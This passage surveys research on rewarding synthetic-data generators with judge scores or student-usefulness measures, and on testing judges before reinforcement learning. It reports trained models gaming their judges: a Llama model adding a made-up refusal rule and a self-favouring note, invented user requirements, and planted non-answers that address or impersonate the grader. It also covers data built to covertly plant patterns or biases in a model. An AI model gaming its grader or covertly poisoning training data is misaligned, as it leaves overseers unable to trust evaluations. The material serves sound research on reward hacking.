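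### Do high scores mean useful data?

The largest test of this assumption is AgoraBench, the benchmark used for the comparison of six generators described earlier. Kim and colleagues had the generators write new examples, write responses to given instructions, and improve existing examples, each in mathematics, code and general instruction-following. They tried to predict the students' gains from properties that a publisher could use as a reward, such as judges' scores, difficulty, diversity, and how predictable the responses were to the untrained student.

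No single property stood out. Kim and colleagues explained 32.5% of the variance in the students' gains with a regression on five components, which combined all the properties with the generator's own problem-solving ability. They also state that the five components explain 93.4% of this variance, but that figure comes from a principal component analysis, which measures how well a few combinations summarise the original measurements, not how well they predict the gains. Problem-solving ability alone predicted the gains less well, with an R² below 0.1 or no statistically significant relationship. A parallel study that they cite, *Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, reached the conclusion in its title but covered only the writing of responses to given instructions.

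The code results show how badly a judge's ranking can fail. The table lists the six generators' scores for writing new programming examples, ordered by how much their data helped the student.

| Generator | GPT-4o's grade for the responses (1–5) | Reward model's score | Share of the student's gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.95 | 23.2 | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.59 | 20.4 | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.51 | 7.2 | 55.7% |
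| GPT-4o-mini | 3.96 | −1.2 | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.03 | 20.2 | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.74 | 19.5 | 12.6% |

For programming, GPT-4o gave its highest grade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's data and by far its lowest to Llama-3.1-8B's, which helped the student more than twice as much as Claude's did. Calculated from these figures across the six generators, the correlation with the student's gain is about −0.25 for GPT-4o's grade and about zero for the reward model's score. The corresponding correlations are 0.78 and 0.73 for new mathematics examples, and 0.78 and 0.84 for instruction-following. So both judges predicted the gain fairly well in those two domains but were useless for programming, although six generators are too few for precise estimates. GPT-4o also rated Claude's programming problems the hardest, and they may have been too hard for an 8-billion-parameter student tested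 on short, simple functions.

An average score also doesn't account for the number of examples. In mathematics and instruction-following, a student model trained on 50,000 examples from GPT-4o-mini did better than one trained on 10,000 from GPT-4o, and the larger set cost less than a third as much.

ExpertGenQA, the railway study, supports the same conclusion with a different kind of student, a small search model with about 150 million parameters. The earlier comparison covered two of the study's three methods for generating questions. The third, also called ExpertGenQA, lists the topics in each passage and then asks for a question on each topic in the style of a few expert examples. It produced 7,140 questions that covered 94% of the topics. After training on them, the search model ranked the right passage first for 37.0% of expert questions, compared with 31.1% and 27.6% after training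 on questions from the other two methods and 24.0% before training.

The judges' scores did not reflect these differences. Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the questions on six criteria, and the methods scored almost the same. The method that led to 31.1% scored slightly higher than ExpertGenQA on four of the six, including relevance (4.49 against 4.48) and factual coherence (4.33 against 4.31). The experts' own questions got the lowest grades for creativity, complexity and use of context. MDCure was the weakest method even though it had used its own reward model to discard the lower-scoring half of its output. As described earlier, rephrasing the questions was enough to raise other reward models' scores above those of the expert questions.

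Some measurements that take less compute did rank the three methods correctly. One was topic coverage, and another scored the answers instead of the questions. For the second, Shahgir and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and recorded the reward model's score for the worst one, on the theory that even the worst answer to a good question is decent. This score rose from −8.67 for MDCure to −7.87 and −7.75 for the other two. A related measure, the gap between the best and worst answers, is supposed to be smaller for better questions, but it was smallest for MDCure, probably because simple questions get consistent answers. If a publisher rewarded small gaps, the generator could earn the reward by writing simple questions.

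The comparison covers only three methods, and it favours the two that imitate experts because the 147 expert questions used as the test also supplied the examples in those methods' prompts. Shahgir and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test questions from the training data, but the search models still trained on questions in the style of the test.

Both studies compare whole datasets from different sources. In reinforcement learning, the judge instead chooses between several outputs of one generator for the same prompt. A judge could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, so neither study directly measures how well its judges would work as rewards.

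### Rewarding the effect on a student

The obvious alternative, training a student on the generated data and using its exam score as the reward, yields only one number for the whole dataset. In the largest experiment by Thrush and colleagues, each cycle produced 98,304 texts, which would all share one reward, with no indication of which texts helped. Learning from this reward would require many more datasets, each with its own student, and they estimate that it could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model.

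Their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, gets a separate reward for every text from one training run of the student. It attaches a weight *wᵢ* to each text's contribution to the student's training loss. All the weights equal 1, so they do not affect the training. After the student has trained, the method calculates how the chosen measurement Φ would have changed if a text's weight had been slightly larger:

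*rᵢ* = ∂Φ / ∂*wᵢ*, evaluated at *w* = 1

A text's reward is positive if more of it would have helped and negative if more of it would have hurt. GRPO then trains the generator with these rewards.

With a single step of plain gradient descent, the calculation is short. Let *gᵢ* be the gradient of the student's loss on text *i*, *h* the gradient of its loss on the exam, and *η* the learning rate. The step moves the student's parameters by −*η* Σ *wᵢgᵢ*. If Φ is the negative exam loss, the reward is therefore

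*rᵢ* = *η* × (*h*·*gᵢ*)

A text helps if training on it moves the parameters in the same general direction as training on the exam would. For a student model with two parameters, an exam gradient of (2, −1) and a learning rate of 0.1, a question with gradient (1, −1) scores 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. A question with gradient (1, 3) scores 0.1 × (2 − 3) = −0.1, even if it is well written.

Longer training requires differentiating through every step, including the optimiser. The proof that these rewards approximate the ideal ones covers plain gradient descent with large batches and small steps, but in the experiments, generators succeeded only when the reward calculation used Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training. Adam rescales each parameter's update according to past gradients, so a text's effect is no longer a simple product of two gradients.

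The Spanish experiment compares this reward with the others. After training each generator, Thrush and colleagues trained fresh models on 10 million tokens of its text and measured their perplexity on Spanish stories that had played no part in the reward. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

| Training data for the student | Llama 3.2 Instruct | Llama 3.2 Base |
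|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 163 |
| Untrained generator | 218 | 145 |
| Generator rewarded by embedding similarity | 207 | 164 |
| Generator rewarded by language classifier | 368 | 311 |
| Generator rewarded by Dataset Policy Gradient | 31 | 20 |
| Real Spanish stories | 18 | 14 |

The generator learned from the reward alone to write stories and then to write them in Spanish. Its data also improved the base model, which had not been the student during the generator's training, and the gain held over far more text than the single training step used to compute each reward. Dataset Policy Gradient gave the lowest perplexity of all the trained generators in German, French and Italian, although its proportional gain was smallest in German. However, the target of predicting stories in another language is easy to recognise in the text, and none of the experiments had a student learn a subject such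 as biology.

Fan and colleagues use a cheaper estimate in a more practical setting. The model they train, with 8 billion parameters, does not write the data itself. It reads a source document and writes a rubric for it, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, then writes a question and answer that follow the rubric. The reward for a valid pair is its influence score, and an invalid one gets −0.1. The influence score is a sum over saved checkpoints of the student:

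influence = Σ *ηₖ* × cos( *hₖ*, *uₖ* )

At checkpoint *k*, *hₖ* is the gradient on the test-like validation questions, *uₖ* is the direction Adam would move the student after training on the synthetic pair, and *ηₖ* is the average learning rate. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so a pair can't get a higher reward just by producing a large gradient. The student trains once, on a tenth of the data from the untrained system, and then stays fixed while the rubric writer trains. Processing about 20,000 samples took 10 hours on eight H200 GPUs.

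To check the score, Fan and colleagues drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 pairs and trained a student on each. The subsets' influence scores explained 57% of the variance in student accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. That is better than the 32.5% from AgoraBench, but this test compares samples from a single pool, while AgoraBench compares different generators. Fan and colleagues also tested the score only on data that had not been selected for a high score. The score could predict accuracy less well once a generator has been trained hard to raise it.

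The students did improve. After training on the humanities data, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 22.8% to 57.0% on history questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The same model's official instruction-tuned version scored 49.9%, and training on the best of the other datasets gave 52.8%. On a reading-comprehension test, the model trained on the humanities data scored 65.4%, well below the official version's 80.7%. The main comparison is with other public datasets, not with data from the untrained rubric writer, so part of the gain may come from having a 235-billion-parameter model write the examples.

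The reward also reflects the quality of a rubric only indirectly, because the larger model can by chance produce a good or a bad question from the same rubric. Fan and colleagues note that this can make training unstable, especially with few rubrics per document. Groups of 10 or 15 rubrics reached higher rewards than groups of five.

### Questions for one student and one teacher model

*Ask to Distill* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write questions for on-policy distillation. In this method, the student answers a question, a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token of that answer, and the student is trained to move towards those probabilities. The synthetic data consist only of questions, which are easier to write than questions with answers. A question is useful if the student's answer contains something for the teacher to correct.

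The generator starts as a copy of the student. For each new question, a frozen student writes one answer, and every token of the answer gets a score:

*sₜ* = min( *δₜ* / *δ*ᵣₑ𝒇 , 1 ) × *ωₜ*

Here *δₜ* is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, limited to each model's most likely tokens, and *δ*ᵣₑ𝒇 is a fixed reference value. The factor *ωₜ* is the probability that the teacher model assigns to the student's most likely tokens. It matters because the later distillation adjusts only those tokens. If the models disagree enough at one position to reach the cap of 1, but the teacher puts only 10% of its probability on the student's most likely tokens, the position scores 0.1. A position with half the reference disagreement and 90% of the teacher's probability on those tokens scores 0.45.

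The question's reward adds up these scores over an answer of *L* tokens, with three corrections:

reward = length factor × diversity factor × ( Σ *sₜ* ) / *L*^*α*

A plain sum would favour questions with long answers, and an average would not reflect how much there is to learn, so the exponent *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, an answer twice as long with the same average score would get 1.41 times the reward. The length factor shrinks as the answer uses up its token budget, and the diversity factor shrinks when many questions in the batch have similar wording, with questions grouped as in R-Zero. Sun and colleagues found that removing the length factor, the diversity factor or *ωₜ* lowered the student's accuracy on all three competition-mathematics tests they used for this check.

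Each score in the table is an average over several benchmarks and three runs. The untrained questions come from the student before any reinforcement learning, and the real questions come from existing question sets.

| Student and task | Before distillation | Untrained questions | Real questions | Trained generator's questions | Teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
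| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B, mathematics | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, code, 4B teacher model | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, code, 30B teacher model | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, customer-service tasks | 14.4 | 37.3 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 |

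Students distilled on the trained generator's questions had the highest average score in every row. But for Qwen3-1.7B, distillation on questions from the untrained generator accounted for 15.4 of the 20.5 points gained, and training the generator added the other 5.1. Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. On one competition set of 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 36.7 with real questions chosen for high disagreement and 35.4 with the trained generator's questions.

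These results are unusually direct evidence about a data generator, because they include the untrained generator for comparison and measure students on tasks outside the reward. Sun and colleagues call the reward a surrogate for learning value, not an estimate of the student's improvement. The reward is also specific to one pair of models at one moment. On a set of code benchmarks where the student scored 41.0 and the teacher 55.6, repeating the whole procedure with the improved student added only 0.3 points in the second round and a total of 0.5 by the end of the third.

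### How a generator can exploit a usefulness reward

If the reward is based on usefulness, the generator can overfit the measure of usefulness instead of the judge. Suppose the publisher rewards questions for how much they raise the student's score on a multiple-choice biology exam, where the longest option is usually correct. Questions that teach the student to pick the longest option would then earn a high reward. The student's score would rise without the student learning any biology, and only a different exam would reveal this.

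The medical experiment by Fan and colleagues has a weakness of this kind. Their influence score used the official test questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and they also evaluated the student on MedQA, one of their six benchmarks. The rise in its MedQA score from 51.5% to 58.8% therefore doesn't show how well the student would do on new questions. The other five benchmarks are better evidence. On one of them, which asks about research abstracts, the student's score rose from 65.9% to 80.7%.

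Reading the data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Thrush and colleagues trained a generator to produce text that would encode the number 67, as a pattern of 6 by 7 pixels, in the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, when it was trained on that text. The prompt asked only for paraphrases of Wikipedia articles. After training, the generator still wrote coherent paraphrases, but the weights of the model trained on them came close to the pattern in a first run and matched every pixel in a second, which used different articles. Since the method works for any differentiable measurement, Thrush and colleagues warn that someone could use it to plant biases or unwanted behaviour in a model through data that looks harmless.

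A less deliberate case occurred in the Spanish experiment, where one generator, trained with rewards calculated for plain gradient descent, never learned to write Spanish. Students trained on its text still improved on the Spanish stories, and their perplexity fell from 204 to 54. A publisher who read that data would have had no reason to expect the improvement, and might miss a harmful effect in the same way.

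The text can also stop making sense while the reward keeps rising. When the target was to shrink GPT-2's output weights, the generator's paraphrases had become strings of unrelated words by the end of training, because the reward didn't require readable text. A judge of quality would have scored this text low immediately, which is a reason to combine the two kinds of reward. Fan and colleagues do this in a simple way by requiring a pair to pass automatic checks on format, triviality and safety before its influence counts.

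*Ask to Distill* leaves more of this to filtering. Its reward doesn't check that the teacher model is right or that the question can be answered, so a question on which the teacher model is confidently wrong can score as well as one it answers correctly. After training, Sun and colleagues discard questions that give away their answer, lack necessary context or refer to a missing figure, and then remove near-duplicates in wording or meaning. These filters keep bad questions out of the final dataset, but by then the generator has already been rewarded for writing them.

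## Testing the judge before training against it

Looking for the judge's blind spots before training can save a publisher from paying for a whole run in which the generator exploits them. The usual test is to have teachers and the judge grade the same few hundred exam questions and measure how well their grades agree. A judge that fails this test is useless as a reward. Passing doesn't guarantee that a judge will work in training, though, and experiments from 2026 suggest that the level of agreement is a poor guide to which judges will.

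### What agreement on a fixed test set can miss

Liu and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. For numerical scores it is

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same output, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between two scores picked at random from the whole set. Judges who always agree get 1, and judges whose scores are unrelated get about 0. (Liu and colleagues multiply the result by 100.)

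Because alpha averages over the test set, a large but rare error hardly affects it. Suppose the grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which makes *D*ₑ 12.5. Suppose also that the judge's grades match the teachers' except on questions with a scholarly-sounding but wrong answer key, which it scores 6 points too high. If one test question in 200 has such a key, *D*ₒ is 36/200 = 0.18 and alpha is 0.986. If training then led the generator to write only such questions, every score would be 6 points too high.

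The figure is also too high if someone has adjusted the judge to fit the test questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated the code in software directories from 1 to 5. After Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 directories, the judge matched the reference grade exactly on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the full suite of 54. If the 54 include the 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

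This case involved no reinforcement learning. Twelve matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate between 52% and 96%, so the first figure was too imprecise to mean much even before the tuning. Engineers graded only those 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their grades labelled the other 39, so some of the drop may come from the model's labels. Still, a publisher should test the judge on questions that it did not use to adjust the rubric.

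Even a large, untouched test set counts every error equally, and training doesn't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the logit of an output *y* (the number that the model turns into a probability) at the rate

*p*(*y*) × ( *s*(*y*) − average score )

where *p*(*y*) is the output's current probability and *s*(*y*) its judge score. An error on an output that the generator almost never writes therefore has almost no effect. Neither does giving a terrible question a 4 instead of a 2, if the generator's questions average 6. Some errors even help, since a judge that underrates a common but mediocre kind of output can keep the generator from settling on it.

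The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified model and exact gradients. They also guarantee only for a limited time that a rare error stays harmless, and longer training requires the misjudged output to be rarer at the start. Shang and colleagues then built versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by the harm it should do. These usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

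A fixed test set is a better guide when the generator doesn't change. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model does in best-of-n sampling, which draws *n* outputs from a model that isn't being trained and keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the result also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same lineage, which a benchmark of reward models alone can't measure.

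### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of judges' test-set agreement with their behaviour in training. The models trained against these judges answered instructions and did not write training data. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge and scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned to reproduce these scores.

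The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation). They then trained with GRPO, receiving a reward of 1 − (error)²/81 for each score, where 81 is the largest possible squared error. This second stage mostly improved their formatting, reducing malformed replies, such as those that repeated themselves without stopping, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

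Each judge then provided the reward for training models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions. A full run with a reasoning judge used 64 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, half of them to run the judge, so testing a judge by training against it takes a lot of compute.

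The table lists eight of the judges by their agreement with the gold judge on 738 test answers.

| Judge | Agreement (alpha × 100) | Result in training, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Exploitation |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | High scores at the end |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Exploitation |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
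| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Exploitation |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | High scores at the end |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Exploitation |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Exploitation |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to exploitation, while training against the 4B judge with long reasoning, which ranked sixth, did not appear to. The 8B judge without distillation had almost the same agreement as that 4B judge but did lead to exploitation. A publisher choosing by agreement alone would have picked a judge from the top of the table, with a good chance of getting one that led to exploitation.

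Agreement did separate very poor judges from plausible ones. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model without reasoning had an agreement of only 41.7. When Qwen3-4B was used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, it quickly gave higher scores to the models trained against it, but their scores from the gold judge improved little.

Models trained against larger non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak under the gold judge and started to decline later, but all of them declined, including those trained against the 14B judge. Most ended with the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Models trained against the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B) also declined, though they peaked higher and fell less far than those trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

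Giving the judge a rubric raised its agreement but did not stop the trained models from exploiting it. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a list of criteria for each instruction and gave the list to the 14B non-reasoning judge. Agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9 for the untuned judge and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the tuned one.

Longer reasoning, however, improved both agreement and the training result. The three versions of the 8B judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before giving a score. Models trained against the version with the shortest reasoning reached high scores from that judge fastest and lost the most under the gold judge.

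Judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one had similar results. A non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and a reasoning judge on 94.8%, but only training against the non-reasoning judge led to exploitation. Comparisons take a lot of compute in GRPO because a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. Training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

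### A gold judge with the same blind spot

These scores favour judges that reason at length, but the answers Liu and colleagues read show that the scores alone are not enough to recommend one. Under the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By step 1,100, the Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge was using the refusal trick described earlier, consistently, in more than 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected. It tailored the made-up rule to each request and marked its answer as finished before adding the note in its own favour.

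The gold judge's instructions already warned against answers written to manipulate the grader. Liu and colleagues revised the instructions several times to counter this particular trick, but the trick still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the Llama model above Gemini 2.5. A second Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark. One of its tricks was to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark the other model down for missing them.

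These tricks worked on judges from 2025 and may not work on newer ones. The two Qwen models also did not score as high on Arena-Hard. But for the Llama model at least, the entry "high scores at the end" doesn't mean good answers.

Distillation probably copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so tricks that worked on the distilled judges also worked on the gold judge. Models trained against judges without distillation found other tricks, which the gold judge detected. If this is right, a publisher who trains a judge on a commercial model's grades can't use that model to check the judge. Teachers have to read some of the highest-scoring questions, and a judge not derived from the commercial model can help monitor the run.

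### Reasoning, size and model family

In a second 2026 study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found the reverse for reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using judges from the same family. They used online DPO, in which the model writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the update makes that story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, had learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes.

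Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained the better writer, according to the gold judge. With a 4B judge and a 4B writer, the writer's peak rating was 961 with the immediate judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. (These are Elo ratings, which summarise the gold judge's pairwise comparisons.)

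Training the 4B reasoning judge had raised its agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%, but this brought no lasting benefit to the writer trained against it. The writer's rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a writer trained against the judge's original version, with no fine-tuning, was rated 542. In a separate test, versions of the reasoning judge saved midway through training could produce better writers than the final, more accurate version.

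The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues found that models exploit judges trained this way. Liu and colleagues also used a gold judge that reasoned at length, while Raychev and colleagues used one that answered immediately. In both studies, the judges trained most like the gold judge generally produced the models that the gold judge rated highest. This may be better evidence of shared blind spots than of whether reasoning makes a better judge, and people would have to read the stories to settle the question.

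Judge size helped more clearly in the story experiments. Among judges that answered immediately, larger ones produced a better 4B writer, even beyond the writer's size. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges. These results give a publisher with a 3B generator some reason to pay for a larger judge.

Size is a less reliable guide across model families. The school mathematics experiments of *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured how far each judge was fooled by the share of wrong answers it accepted, rescaled so that 0 is its starting rate and 1 means that it accepts everything:

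fooled fraction = (current rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less, but judges of similar size differed widely across families. Late in training with the 0.5B model, the fooled fraction for judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. A Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters reached 0.82, slightly less than the OLMo-2 judge.

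In this study, a static measure did have some predictive value: the judge's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. AUC on the model's own answers before training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the fooled fraction, so better judges tended to be fooled less. The evidence is thin, with 12 pairings of model and judge, two to four runs each, and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The results may differ from those of the other studies partly because the test material did. This study used outputs of the model it was about to train, while Raychev and colleagues used human-written stories.

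### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues asked a more specific question, which flaw of a judge a model will exploit first. Since a flaw has to both appear and earn a reward, they multiplied the two rates:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose each training step uses 256 samples, 4% of them have a certain flaw, and the judge accepts half of these. The exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 5 rewarded flaws per step. A second flaw appears in only 0.3% of samples, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.003 × 0.9, or about 0.7. Testing the judge alone would make the second flaw look more dangerous, although training would reward the first about seven times as often.

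The experiments trained one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges compared each answer with the correct one and accepted or rejected it. Lyu and colleagues examined 14 kinds of non-answer, such as stray symbols, solutions that stop after the opening, unsupported claims to be correct, and text that impersonates the system or instructs the grader. They measured how often each judge accepted an example of each kind on 471 problems.

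The model rarely wrote these non-answers by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses before training fell into any of the 14 kinds, giving an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the flaws deliberately. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each kind of non-answer. They rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that every kind appeared at every share. They then drew 4,000 samples from each version on each set of problems to measure how often the flaws appeared.

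The main experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. Exploitation counted as started when wrong but accepted answers of one kind rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the flaw that rose first was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw that the judge accepted most often in 6 of those runs, and the most common flaw in 2. In 5 runs, it was neither.

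Exposure had a smaller advantage over other predictors in predicting whether a flaw would be exploited at all. Lyu and colleagues compared every exploited flaw with every unexploited one across 24 of the runs. Ranking by exposure put the exploited flaw higher in 97.4% of these pairs, and ranking by the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in 93.7%. A publisher who can test only the judge would still learn a good deal by feeding it flawed examples.

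The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation, scoring 37.9%, which is below chance. The comparison is a little unfair to accuracy, because a judge has only one accuracy figure for all 14 flaws. But a direct comparison of two judges showed the same problem. A judge fine-tuned to check answers was 97.9% accurate on the model's own responses, while its base model was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. Fine-tuning had improved the judge on ordinary answers but made it far more likely to accept two of the non-answers.

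Using a larger judge gave no protection either. The largest, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters and its reasoning switched off, accepted a single punctuation mark as the correct answer on 85% of the problems. The smallest, a model with 0.5 billion parameters built for comparing answers, accepted each of the 14 examples on at most 0.4% of the problems, and no run exploited it.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The judge typically had to reward a flaw several hundred times first (234 to 804 times in the main runs), and a fit to the data gave

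step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For an exposure of 5.1, this is about step 52, and for an exposure of 0.7 it is about step 410, after the 300-step runs had ended. The lowest exposure at which any flaw took off in the main runs was 1.92. Lyu and colleagues then planted only two flaws at a time, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first flaw to be exploited in all six of these runs, though exploitation began somewhat earlier than the formula predicted.

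### Why hard prompts are riskier

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The model exploited a flaw on the hard problems in seven of these pairs, and never on the easy ones. Some flaws on easy problems did not spread even with exposures as high as 9.4.

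The cause is probably the way GRPO compares outputs within a group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*) )

An accepted non-answer has an advantage of 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers, as it did on hard problems, and 0.69 when it accepts 65%, as it did on easy ones. On a hard problem, the non-answer may be the only accepted output in its group, and so the only one that training reinforces. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

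Hard prompts should also be riskier under PPO, even though dividing by the standard deviation is specific to GRPO. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without this division, an accepted answer would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.35 on easy ones. A PPO value model that correctly forecasts the judge's acceptance rate would give similar advantages. The claim about PPO is an inference, since all these runs used GRPO.

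To spread, a flaw must also be accepted more often than the model's average answer. In one run, the judge accepted text posing as a system message 30% of the time, only slightly above its 26% acceptance rate for all the model's answers. This flaw had the highest exposure after Lyu and colleagues blocked another one, yet it stayed rare. Multiplying a flaw's frequency by its expected advantage, instead of by its acceptance rate, ranked exploited flaws above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time. This product is close to the rate that Shang and colleagues derived.

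These results all depend on planted flaws. Three control runs used hard problems and the most vulnerable judge but planted no flaws, and they showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which of several available flaws a model exploits, but not how often a model trained in the ordinary way has a flaw available to exploit.

### Testing a judge for a data generator

None of these studies trained a data generator. A publisher could adapt the exposure test, but would be extrapolating from a model that solved mathematics problems and whose answers were graded by a yes-or-no judge.

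The first step is to draw perhaps 4,000 questions from the generator after its warm start, using the same kinds of prompts as in training. The test has to measure what this generator writes, so a few hundred existing exam questions can't replace this sample. Teachers then read the 200 questions with the highest judge scores, which takes a little over three hours at a minute each, and list the flaws in the bad ones. The publisher can add flaws known from other judges, then use a program or a language model to count each kind in the full sample, with teachers checking some of the labels.

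The judge's side needs a new definition, since a judge that grades from 1 to 10 doesn't accept or reject anything. One option is to count a flawed question as rewarded when the judge scores it above the average for the same prompt but teachers would put it below. Another is to write each question twice, with and without the flaw, and compare the scores. Shahgir and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they rephrased the railway questions.

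The table shows what such a test might find for the exam generator with 128 questions per training cycle. The numbers are invented.

| Flaw | Share of questions | Share of these that the judge rewards | Rewarded per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long clinical story, trivial question | 5% | 60% | 3.8 |
| Wrong but learned-sounding answer key | 3% | 35% | 1.3 |
| Question gives away its answer | 8% | 10% | 1.0 |
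| Text addressed to the grader | none in 4,000 | 90% | under 0.1 |

The clinical stories are the most urgent problem, although giveaways are more common and text addressed to the judge fools it more easily. The last row gives an upper limit because a flaw that doesn't occur in 4,000 samples has a true share below about 0.075%, with 95% confidence. At most 0.1 such questions would therefore appear per cycle, on average.

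The threshold of 1.92 and the formula for the starting step shouldn't be reused in other setups, since they come from one small model, one learning rate and runs without a KL penalty. The ranking is more likely to transfer. The control runs are also less reassuring for a data generator, because a model that solves mathematics problems has almost no reason to answer with a stray symbol, while long openings and academic phrasing are normal in exam questions. A blind spot for style may therefore have high exposure from the start, even if nobody planted it.

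Hard prompts carry more risk, so the publisher should calculate exposure separately for prompts on which most of the generator's questions score poorly. For an exam generator, these might be textbook sections that consist mainly of a table or a list of names. Good questions are hard to write for such sections, and a bad question made to look good may be the best of its group.

It also helps to check how the software scores a reply from the judge that it can't read. In one of Wahi's early systems, an automatic optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the expected scores, and the software filled in a 3 each time without warning. Because the human grades averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken prompt. In reinforcement learning, a default score like this would reward a generator for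 any text that made the judge's reply unreadable. Lyu and colleagues counted unreadable replies as rejections, which avoids the problem.

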